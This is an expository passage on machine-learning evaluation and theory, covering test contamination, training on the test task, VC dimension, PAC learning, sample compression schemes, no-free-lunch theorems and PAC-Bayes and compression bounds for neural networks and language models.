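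A test is contaminated when its items are in the training data, a problem older than language models. Liao and colleagues cite a finding that a tenth of the test images in CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, had duplicates in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered some models' accuracy by as much as 14 per cent in relative terms. Copies are harder to find in text. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that a model can encounter test questions in paraphrase or in datasets derived from the benchmark, and that a search for matching strings misses both.

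Careful developers now check their training data for more than exact copies of test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 command-line training tasks against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. But such a check covers only the data the developer has. If the developer started from another company's model, that model's training data could still contain the test items.

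Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that for most language models the public has no figures on the overlap between training and test data. People outside the company can't measure this overlap without access to the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues argue that developers should publish the figures.

Contamination doesn't always raise a score by much. Experiments have shown that scores rise with the size of the model and with the number of copies of the test in its training data. But a 2025 experiment by Bordt and colleagues found almost no effect in models trained on very large amounts of text for their size, as leading models are. *The Contamination Paradox* reconciles these results by arguing that memorisation depends on how many parameters a model has and on how much memorising the test would reduce its training loss. Memorising a few copies among trillions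 of words reduces that loss very little. A developer who knows the number of parameters and the reduction in loss might be able to estimate how much contamination raised the score, which users can't do from the score alone.

A developer can also raise a score without using any test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, say a model is "training on the test task" whenever its developer uses knowledge about a test to prepare it, such as by adding many multiple-choice questions to the training data. They don't regard this as cheating. If the model has never seen the actual test questions, its score can still be a sound estimate of its accuracy on questions of that kind. But comparisons between models become less reliable, because the model with the higher score may simply have had more training on such questions.

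Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' remedy is to train every model further on the same task-specific data before the test. They applied it to MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Before the adjustment, newer models seemed to get more accuracy from the same amount of training computation. Afterwards, the relation between training computation and accuracy was the same for old and new models. The adjustment also weakened the evidence for emergent abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly above a certain size. On MMLU, accuracy began to rise in much smaller models, and the researchers report that, in general, emergence largely disappeared.

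Sealed test questions, like those in NIST's new programme, prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a developer who knows the format can still train on similar questions. Giving every model the same extra training before the test addresses this problem, but companies don't always allow it. The adjusted score also describes a model that has had that extra training, so it helps researchers compare methods but doesn't give the error rate of the version that customers use.

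## What do generalisation bounds guarantee, and what must they assume?

A held-out test uses up labelled examples that could have helped to train a better model. A generalisation bound needs no held-out examples, because it limits how far a model's expected error can exceed its error on its training examples. With such a bound, the email provider could train a filter on all 10,000 labelled messages and still have a limit on its expected error on new mail. To use the bound, the provider must decide in advance which filters the learning program may choose from.

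### Correcting the training error

Suppose 1,000 filters label messages by tossing coins, and a learning program keeps the one that does best on ten training messages. Each filter has one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right, so the chance that at least one does is about 62 per cent. In that case, the program would keep a filter that makes no training errors but mislabels half of all new mail. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to this filter, because the program picked it for its score on those same messages.

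The remedy is to cover every filter that the program could have picked, using the union bound. Suppose each possible filter has a description b bits long, in a code fixed before anyone sees the data. There are at most 2ᵇ such descriptions. With m training examples, the chance that any filter's training error is ε or more away from its expected error is therefore at most 2 · 2ᵇ · exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ, the permitted chance of failure, and solving for ε gives

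|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ √((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all the filters at once, including the one that the program picks.

Suppose the program chooses words from a list of 100 suspicious ones, and the filter flags any message that contains a chosen word. Each word takes one bit (used or not used), so b is 100 and there are about 10³⁰ possible filters. For 10,000 messages and 95 per cent confidence, b ln 2 is 69.3 and ln(2/δ) is 3.7, so the margin is √(73.0/20,000), or about 6 percentage points. If the chosen filter mislabels 2 per cent of the training messages, its expected error is at most about 8 per cent. Holding out 2,000 messages for testing would give a margin of 3 points, which is a tighter guarantee even for this small class of filters, but would leave fewer messages for training.

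Each extra bit doubles the number of filters but adds only 0.69 to the sum under the square root, so the bound can cover many filters. But for a large model with a billion bits and the same 10,000 messages, the margin is about 186, or 18,600 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the bound is vacuous. Bringing the margin back to 6 points would take about 95 billion training examples.

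### Lines in the plane

Counting descriptions doesn't work when a class contains infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose a spam filter looks only at the number of links in a message and its share of capital letters. Each message is then a point in a plane, and the filter draws a straight line and marks everything on one side as spam. There are infinitely many such lines, but many of them give the same labels on a given sample.

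Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured a class of hypotheses by the labellings it can produce. A class shatters a set of points if, for every labelling of those points, some hypothesis in the class produces it. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size.

Lines shatter any three points that are not in a row, since a line can separate any one point from the other two or leave all three on the same side. They can't shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, no line can separate it from all three. Otherwise the points are the corners of a four-sided figure, and no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, because the diagonals cross. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3.

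A model's VC dimension can be much larger than its number of adjustable parameters. The standard example, as Sterkenburg explains in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024), is the set of curves sin(αx). Their only parameter is α, but their VC dimension is infinite because a curve that oscillates fast enough can match any labelling of suitably placed points.

A class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most (m + 1)ᵈ ways. For lines and 10,000 messages, that is about 10¹² of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ conceivable labellings, or roughly the number of 40-bit descriptions. The union bound can't use this count directly, because the available labellings depend on which messages are in the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by comparing the sample with an imaginary second one of the same size, so that only the labellings of the two samples together matter. Their 1971 inequality gives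 a margin of about 17 percentage points for lines and 10,000 messages, and later proofs give smaller margins.

### When a class can be learned

A class of hypotheses has *uniform convergence* if, for every margin ε and every chance of failure δ, there is a sample size beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class has an empirical error within ε of its expected error. The same sample size must work for every data distribution.

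A class of hypotheses is *PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if some method, given enough examples from any distribution, returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose expected error is within ε of the best in the class. Unlike Valiant's original definition, this one doesn't assume that the class contains a perfect hypothesis, and it sets no limit on computation time.

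Uniform convergence makes a very simple method work. Empirical risk minimisation picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors. If every empirical error is within ε of the expected error, then:

1. the chosen hypothesis has an expected error at most ε above its training error;
2. its training error is no higher than that of the best hypothesis in the class;
3. the best hypothesis has a training error at most ε above its own expected error.

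The chosen hypothesis is therefore within 2ε of the best.

The fundamental theorem of statistical learning establishes that, for tasks with two labels, four conditions on a class are equivalent: it is PAC learnable, it has uniform convergence, empirical risk minimisation learns it, and its VC dimension d is finite. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

Sterkenburg divides a learned hypothesis's expected error into approximation error, which is the error of the best hypothesis in the class, and estimation error, which is whatever the learner adds by failing to find that hypothesis. The theorem limits only the estimation error. If the best possible line mislabels 30 per cent of mail, more data will only bring the provider's filter closer to that error rate. A richer class may contain a better filter, but finding it takes more examples.

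The guarantee also assumes that the examples are i.i.d. and that the provider chose the class before seeing them. Because it must hold for the worst possible distribution, it often overstates how many examples are needed. Sterkenburg cites experiments from 1992 in which much smaller samples were enough.

### Rebuilding a rule from a few examples

Another way to show that a rule will generalise is to count how many training examples are needed to reconstruct it. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with rectangles. Suppose that spam is exactly the mail inside some upright rectangle in the plane, and that the learner draws the smallest such rectangle around all the spam in its sample of 10,000 messages. At most four messages, one on each side, determine this rectangle. Anyone who receives those messages can redraw it and correctly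 label the rest of the sample.

A sample compression scheme generalises this. A compressor selects at most k labelled examples from the sample and may add a short string of bits. A reconstructor must use only these to produce a rule that labels the whole sample correctly. The limits on the number of examples and bits may depend on the class but not on the sample size.

In 1986 Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proved that any class with such a scheme is PAC learnable. For the rectangles, fixing the four messages fixes the rule, so the other 9,996 messages work like a held-out test. A rule with an expected error above ε labels all of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)⁹⁹⁹⁶. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose up to four messages out of 10,000, and the union bound multiplies the probability by that number. At 95 per cent confidence, the expected error is therefore below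 0.4 per cent. This is far better than the 6 points for word lists, mainly because the rectangle makes no training errors, which is unrealistic for real spam.

The description-length bound corresponds to a compressor that sends bits but no examples. Sending examples is more powerful, because a few of them can identify a rule from an infinite class.

Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether, conversely, every class of finite VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. Thirty years later, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved that it does, with a scheme whose size grows exponentially with d. In 1995, Sally Floyd and Warmuth had conjectured that a size proportional to d is enough. A weaker conjecture required only that the size be polynomial in d.

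In November 2026 Cai and colleagues proved the weaker conjecture. Their scheme needs on the order of d² log² d examples and d log² d extra bits. The stronger conjecture is still open (Chernikov, 2026, *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*).

In the new scheme, the compressor and reconstructor use the same order for all the rules in the class, fixed in advance. Some of the examples the compressor sends are used only to group together rules that label those examples identically. The first rule from each group in this order gets a vote. The remaining examples set the weights of the votes through a standard procedure that repeatedly moves weight away from rules that make mistakes. The weighted majority then labels the whole sample correctly.

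The hard part is choosing the examples that form the groups, because the first rule in a group may be a bad one. The compressor adds examples in rounds, which splits the groups further. Cai and colleagues show that each round either produces good-enough representatives or increases the entropy of a probability distribution over the groups by a fixed amount. The finite VC dimension limits the number of groups, and therefore the entropy, so the process must end after about d log d rounds.

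Google researchers asked Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on the Gemini 4 Carbon model, to resolve the conjecture, and it found the proof on its own, without hints. Its first scheme had a size of about d¹⁶, which it then reduced in several steps, at a total cost of about $344. The researchers simplified the proof and related it to earlier work.

The classes covered by the new theorem were already known to be learnable, so it gives the provider no new reason to trust a filter. The theorem is interesting because it shows a closer link between learning and summarising than anyone had proved. With two labels, anything that can be learned from examples can also be condensed into a fairly small number of them. This does not always hold with infinitely many labels, and Cai and colleagues cite a learnable class of that kind that has no compression scheme of bounded size.

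### No free lunch

All these results begin with a hypothesis class, and a small example shows why they need one. Suppose there are only four kinds of message: plain, with a link, with an attachment, and with both. The provider has seen that plain messages are legitimate and that messages with only a link are spam, but it has not seen the other two kinds. One learning method labels a message as spam exactly when it has a link, so it predicts that messages with only an attachment are legitimate and that messages with both are spam. A contrived method predicts the reverse for the two unseen kinds.

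| True label, attachment only | True label, both | Errors of "links mean spam" | Errors of the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| legitimate | legitimate | 1 | 1 |
| legitimate | spam | 0 | 2 |
| spam | legitimate | 2 | 0 |
| spam | spam | 1 | 1 |

Each method makes four errors in eight predictions. Any other method would too, because whichever two predictions it makes, both are right in one row, only one is right in two rows, and neither is right in the remaining row. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example with the same count, in which someone has tasted six of eight kinds of oatmeal.

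In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result. Every learning method's error on cases outside its training data is one half when averaged equally over all possible situations. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this reading, choosing the model with the best cross-validation score is no more formally justified than choosing the one with the worst. Some philosophers have seen the theorems as an extreme form of scepticism about learning from experience.

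Critics reply that the equal average assumes its conclusion. Giving the four rows the same weight treats each unseen label as a coin toss, which no one can learn to predict.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, rejects this objection and argues that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool, not an assumption about the world. Saying that some situations are more probable than others doesn't help unless one also says which, because the methods still perform equally well when averaged over all possible weightings of the situations.

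Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that this second average raises the same question at a higher level. They also see no reason to assume that learning situations have probabilities at all. They accept a weaker result that needs no averaging: for any method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. In the table, "links mean spam" fails completely in the third row, where its reverse is perfect. Every such method must therefore favour some patterns over others, a preference that computer scientists call an inductive bias.

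### Justification relative to a class

The theorems treat a learning method as something that receives data and returns a model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer the sceptic by pointing out that many standard methods also need a second input, chosen anew for each problem. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, needs a hypothesis class, which represents what the user is willing to assume.

For a finite class F and m examples, Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that the expected error of empirical risk minimisation, averaged over possible samples, is at most √(ln|F| / 2m) above that of the best hypothesis in the class. For the 100-word filters and 10,000 messages, this is 5.9 percentage points. A method that picks the filter with the most training errors has an expected error at most 5.9 points below that of the worst filter. Both results hold for every data distribution, so relative to a given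 class there is a clear reason to prefer empirical risk minimisation.

This seems to contradict the theorem that both methods do equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the conflict by looking at what the class contains. If the labels are coin tosses, the best and worst of the 100-word filters will both be wrong about half the time, so getting close to the best doesn't help. In some situations, picking the filter with the most training errors does work better on new mail. But when the margin is small and new messages rarely repeat old ones, this can happen only if no filter in the class is much better than guessing.

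The last condition matters because Wolpert counts only errors on cases outside the training data, whereas learning theory usually counts errors on all cases. In the four-message example, the two measures differ greatly because the provider has seen half of all possible messages. In realistic problems, they are often nearly the same. Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the expected difference at less than about one in a million for a problem with 40 yes–no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million training examples.

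### Does this answer Hume?

In the eighteenth century David Hume asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Logic can't justify it, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience can't justify it either, because arguing from the past success of such expectations to their future success assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones.

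Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard the no-free-lunch theorems as a version of the first half of this argument. On the second half, they draw on the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who argue that each inference from experience relies on its own local assumption, such as that these 100 words help to identify spam, rather than on a single general principle that nature is uniform. The provider can defend that local assumption without circular reasoning. But the defence will appeal to earlier experience with spam, which involved other assumptions that also need defending.

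Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this leaves a regress. They say that fully justifying a learning algorithm's conclusions comes down to the original problem of induction. Their reply therefore defeats the claim that all methods are equally unjustified, but it doesn't solve Hume's problem, which now applies to the assumptions.

The choice of class is one of the easier assumptions to defend, because it can be partly tested. If spam labels were coin tosses, the chance that any of the 100-word filters would mislabel fewer than 40 per cent of 10,000 different messages would be less than one in 10⁵⁶. A provider whose filter mislabels only 2 per cent therefore has strong evidence that the class suits the problem. Wolpert is right that, averaged over all possible weightings, a low training error does not indicate a low error on unseen cases, because under such an average the rare successes are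 luck. But to attribute the 2 per cent to luck, the provider would have to have been almost certain beforehand that spam was unpredictable.

The i.i.d. assumption is harder to defend. It implies that future mail will come from the same distribution as past mail, and Hume argued that nobody could justify a very similar claim. No number of training messages can establish it, because they are all from the past.

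In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni treat the problem of induction as the more modest question of which methods are reliable, and argue that learning theory bears directly on it. The fundamental theorem, for example, shows that if its assumptions hold, choosing the rule with the fewest training errors is reliable for classes of finite VC dimension and not for others.

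Harman and Kulkarni also relate VC dimension to Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must rule something out. Popper measured how much a theory rules out partly by counting its adjustable numbers, but they consider VC dimension a better measure. The sine curves support their view, since they have an infinite VC dimension despite having only one adjustable number.

Sterkenburg agrees that one can call such methods reliable but adds that, as with Valiant's urn, the guarantee doesn't cover the particular filter a method has produced.

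### Why prefer a simple class?

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. The description-length bound does not prove them right, as Sterkenburg explains, even though shorter descriptions give smaller margins. The bound depends only on how many rules are in the class. Judea Pearl remarked as early as 1978 that any other set with the same number of rules would give the same result, however complicated the rules were. The length of a description also depends on the language, and anyone can design a code that gives a favourite rule a short description.

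Sterkenburg therefore applies simplicity to whole classes, measured by VC dimension, and gives a means-ends argument for preferring simple ones. The provider starts with some beliefs about spam and wants a learning method that is good relative to them. It can have a method with a learnability guarantee only if it can express those beliefs as a class of finite VC dimension. The lower the dimension, the stronger the guarantee from the same data. The provider thus has a reason to choose the simplest class that fits its beliefs, and the argument doesn't assume that the truth about spam is simple.

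The provider's beliefs also limit how simple the class can be. A class with a single filter has a VC dimension of 0 and an excellent guarantee, but leaves nothing to learn. Often the provider's beliefs are too vague to justify any class small enough for a useful bound. Vapnik's structural risk minimisation is meant for such cases. The provider ranks several classes in advance, perhaps lines, then quadratic curves, then cubic ones. The method picks the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the rule's class. It chooses a curve over a line only if the curve removes enough training errors to outweigh the larger penalty.

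The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objects that the theory gives no guidance on which class to choose before seeing the data. Sterkenburg accepts this, because the argument is only about how to express beliefs that one already has. The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that people act on what they have learned, and that their actions can change the distribution they learned from. For example, senders may reword their messages to get past a spam filter.

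Sterkenburg also concedes that practice is often quite different from the theory. Developers of neural networks rarely derive a hypothesis class from stated beliefs about their problem. They try designs whose inductive biases they don't fully understand, and justify the result mainly by its score on held-out data.

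## Do generalisation bounds say anything about modern neural networks?

Most neural networks have far more adjustable weights than training examples, so bounds based on VC dimension or on the length of a full description are vacuous for them. An experiment in 2016 showed that, for a large family of bounds, better proofs could not bring the bounds down to the error rates seen in tests.

### Networks that memorise random labels

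Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several image classifiers on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They then replaced every label with one drawn at random from the ten classes and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer, even though the labels no longer had any relation to the images.

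| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2 per cent of the randomly assigned labels. On CIFAR-10, the networks could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise.

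If a bound's margin depends only on the hypothesis class, the number of examples and the training error, it is the same for the small Inception network whether the labels are true or random. With random labels, the network has zero training error and an expected error of 90 per cent, so a margin that holds for every distribution must be at least 90 points. The bound therefore cannot rule out an error rate of 90 per cent for the network trained on true labels, whose measured error is about 14 per cent.

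VC bounds are of this kind, and so are bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can match random labels, averaged over many random labellings. The experiment comes close to measuring this directly, and suggests a value near the maximum of 1. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

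Developers often use regularisation, which discourages overfitting by, for example, penalising large weights or randomly cropping the training images. This may effectively shrink the class. But without any regularisation, the small Inception network's test accuracy fell only from 89 to 86 per cent. On ImageNet it fell further, from 78 to 60 per cent, but this was still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. And with a weight penalty and dropout switched on, the ImageNet network still learned 91 per cent of the random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues more generally that if the effective class were simple, the networks would have made many training errors on random labels.

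### When uniform convergence fails

The training method itself may also favour some networks over others. Zhang and colleagues show this for linear models. When many weight settings fit the data exactly, stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the one with the smallest overall size if it starts from zero. But size alone doesn't predict the error. On MNIST, preprocessing the images cut the test error of such a model from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, but raised the size of its weights from 220 to 390.

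Researchers then tried to prove uniform convergence only for the networks that training is likely to reach, typically those with weights below a certain size. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested these bounds by training a five-layer network on MNIST with training sets of different sizes. Ten times as much data cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7, but it raised two leading bounds by a factor of nearly 5, because the weights grew. The bounds behaved better when the network trained on larger batches of examples.

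They then proved that in some cases no bound of this type can work. In a simplified version of their linear example, each message has one informative measurement and a huge number that are random noise. A linear filter starts with all its weights at zero. Training adds the measurements of each spam message in the training set to the weights and subtracts those of each legitimate message.

On any message, the informative measurement moves the filter's score 4 units towards the correct label. On a training message, the noise moves it about 32 units further in the same direction, because the weights include that message's own noise. A new message's noise is unrelated to the weights, and with 1,000 noise measurements for every training message, it typically moves the score by about 1 unit in either direction. The filter therefore misclassifies fewer than one in 10,000 new messages.

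If the sign of all the noise in the training messages is reversed, the informative part still contributes 4 units but the noise contributes −32, so the filter mislabels every message. This reversed sample was as likely to occur as the original, since the noise is symmetric around zero.

Uniform convergence allows for a small share δ of unlucky samples, but the excluded samples must be the same for every filter. On every remaining sample, each filter's empirical error must be within the margin of its expected error. Every sample has a reversed partner, so excluding up to a quarter of the samples still leaves many complete pairs. In such a pair, the filter trained on one sample has an expected error near zero but an error of 100 per cent on the other sample. The margin must therefore be almost 100 points, even if the class contains only filters that training can produce and that work very well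 on new mail.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units. It learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1, and its test error fell as the training set grew. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of them wrong.

This doesn't contradict the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, by which a class is learnable exactly when it has uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem is about learning a class under every distribution, while the puzzle concerns one algorithm on one distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter's result also doesn't rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

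Setting the noise weights in the linear example to zero gives a new filter with a good bound, but that bound doesn't cover the original filter. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks are similar, with a simple overall pattern and many tiny irregularities around the training data. If so, one way to get a useful bound is to remove the irregularities first.

### A different margin for each model

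The union bound can treat some models more favourably than others. Before seeing any data, give every possible model h a prior weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow that model a failure probability of δP(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

If P(h) is 2⁻ᵇ for a model with a b-bit description, this is essentially the description-length bound, except that b can differ between models. The class can be enormous, because the margin depends only on the description of the model that training finds. The bound holds for any prior chosen in advance, but it is useful only if the prior favours models that suit the problem. The choice of prior therefore has the same role as the choice of class in the older theory.

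A network's weights can take any value in a continuous range, so an exact setting usually has a prior probability of zero. PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, gets round this by giving a guarantee for a probability distribution Q over models. Its standard bound is

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m),

where E_Q is the average over models drawn from Q, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from the prior. Suppose the prior spreads a weight evenly over a range and Q confines it to one eighth of that range. This adds ln 8 to the divergence, the equivalent of three bits. If a network still works well after small random changes to its weights, Q can be broad and the margin small.

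In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They searched for a Q that made the bound low. The guarantee covers a randomised network that draws its weights from Q, but does not directly cover an ordinary network with fixed weights.

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues instead made networks easier to describe, first for image classifiers in 2022 and then for language models in 2024. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) summarises the language-model method, SubLoRA. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a network's original weights unchanged and learns a change to each weight matrix as two much smaller matrices. SubLoRA generates these smaller matrices from even fewer numbers, then rounds those numbers and encodes them as bits.

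Language models needed one more change because these bounds require a loss with an upper limit. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, has no such limit. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mixed the model's prediction with a small share α of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and an α of 1 per cent, the loss can't exceed about 22 bits.

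In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) object that compressing the language model this much makes it substantially worse.

### A bound for models trained by reinforcement learning

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) extended compression bounds to a method that developers now widely use to improve language models' reasoning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful answers more likely.

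A language model chooses each token (a word or part of one) partly at random, with probabilities that differ from model to model. Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the model by using an equivalent procedure. They draw a random number for every token in the vocabulary from a fixed distribution, add it to the model's score for that token, and pick the token with the highest total. The prompt and the random numbers then fully determine a given model's answer, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply as before.

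Let A(h) be the model's expected accuracy on new prompts and Â(h) its accuracy on m training prompts, with n sampled answers to each. If C is the number of bits needed to describe how h differs from the base model, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

A(h) ≥ Â(h) − (1 + 1/√n) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

The theorem holds however the developers found h, so they can search with a large model as long as the final one has a short description. Zhu and colleagues do this in four steps:

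1. They train a teacher by reinforcement learning, using an ordinary LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters.
2. They train a student on the same base model, but with only 3,984 adjustable numbers. The student writes answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.
3. They round each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values.
4. They encode the result, including the five values, in as few bits as they can.

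The base model adds nothing to C because it was fixed in advance. The table gives the margin that their formula implies in each domain at 95 per cent confidence. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen training prompts, with 64 answers to each. The margins include 2.2 points to allow for this sampling.

| Domain | Training prompts | Description in bits | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
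| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the student something that carries over to new problems of the same kind.

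But the guarantee covers only the compressed student, which keeps 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. The teacher's adapter takes on average almost 15,000 times as many bits, far too many for a useful bound, so a company that deployed the more accurate teacher would have no guarantee from this theorem. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter on the same base model gave a vacuous bound. Zhu and colleagues add that nobody has shown this degree of compression in much larger models without a loss of accuracy.

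The bound also requires the base model to be independent of the training prompts. Much of the training data came from public collections. If Qwen's developers had already trained the base model on some of the same problems, the theorem would not strictly apply. Contamination can therefore undermine a training-set bound as well as a benchmark score.

### Certifying a network without changing it

Bazinet and colleagues found a way to extend a guarantee from a compressed model, the surrogate, to the original network. The network can be wrong only where the surrogate is also wrong or where the two disagree, so its expected error is at most the surrogate's expected error plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels, which makes it much easier than testing the network on labelled data.

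They tried this on an image classifier that mislabels 5.84 per cent of CIFAR-10's test images. A compressed surrogate had a guaranteed error of at most 20 per cent, and adding its disagreement with the original network gave a bound of 35 per cent for the original. A PAC-Bayes surrogate gave 28 per cent. These bounds are loose, but an earlier one based on the size of the network's weights was about 4 × 10²¹ per cent.

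The tightest bound, 17 per cent, came from a held-out test, in which a surrogate was trained on a random part of the labelled data and tested on the rest.

### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

A bound is tight if it is close to the model's actual expected error. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that when the model class is too rich for the available data, no bound that uses only the training set and the learned model can be tight for all learning algorithms and all distributions.

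The example with four kinds of message, two of them unseen, shows why. Suppose all four kinds are equally common and the provider uses the rule "links mean spam". The filter's expected error is zero if the two unseen kinds follow the same rule, and 50 per cent if they follow the opposite one. The training data and the filter are the same in both cases, so any formula based only on them gives the same number, which is off by at least 25 percentage points in one case.

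Gastpar and colleagues' general theorem covers any class whose VC dimension is at least twice the number of training examples. For these classes, every such formula is off by about 12.5 points or more for at least 49 per cent of the combinations of algorithm and distribution they consider, so the failures are not confined to a few contrived cases.

A bound that also takes the learning algorithm into account can be tighter, but not in every case. An algorithm that always returns the same filter, whatever the data, is easy to assess because its training error works like a test score. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain rich sets of rules well, no bound for it can be tight for every distribution. One example is the set of parity rules, which depend on whether the number of 1s in chosen positions is odd or even. Some neural networks can provably learn such rules.

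Valid bounds remain valid despite this, and they can still be tight in particular cases. Zhu and colleagues' bounds are fairly tight because a short description happened to be enough for good accuracy on their tasks. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which algorithms and distributions a bound is meant for, but acknowledge that others may read their results differently.

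### Do older tools already explain deep learning?

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who worked with Lotfi on the compression bounds, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that neural networks don't need a new theory of generalisation. A learning method can safely use a very flexible class of models if it has a soft preference for simple ones that fit the data, and PAC-Bayes and related tools can describe that preference. Other kinds of model can also fit any labels and still generalise. The linear models that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tried on MNIST did so without regularisation.

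PAC-Bayes theory can give different bounds for true labels and random ones. Let p be the probability that a network with weights drawn at random from the prior matches all m training labels. If Q is the prior restricted to networks that do so, its divergence from the prior is ln(1/p). With two possible labels there are 2ᵐ labellings, and their probabilities add up to 1, so for nearly all random labellings p is close to 2⁻ᵐ or smaller. The margin is then about 59 points or more, which is vacuous. For real labels p can be far larger, and the margin smaller, if randomly drawn networks tend to compute simple functions and the true rule is simple too.

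Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tested a bound of this type. The bound rose with the test error as they corrupted more labels, and it correctly ranked three image datasets by difficulty. But they estimated p with an approximation that suits extremely wide networks. The estimate ignores how the network was trained, so it can't explain why one training method works better than another.

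Most other measures did worse in their tests. One of the most respected is the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along all routes through a network. Zhang and Louis trained a standard image network on small pictures of clothing. On small training sets, changing the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) lowered the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, and reducing the new optimiser's step size then raised it to 100,000 or more, but the test error barely changed.

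Some researchers think a good measure of generalisation should depend on the optimiser, because the optimiser affects what a network learns. Zhang and Louis agree, but only where changing the optimiser also changes the network's predictions. They prove that for some networks one can enormously increase the weights during training without changing any prediction, so weight size alone can't explain generalisation.

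They also question whether Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 bounds explain generalisation. The complexity term hardly changed as the training set grew. Most of the bound came from the compressed network's training error, which was large even though the original network had almost none. They therefore think the bound mainly measures how good the compression is. Wilson's general argument could still be right, but these bounds are weak evidence for it.

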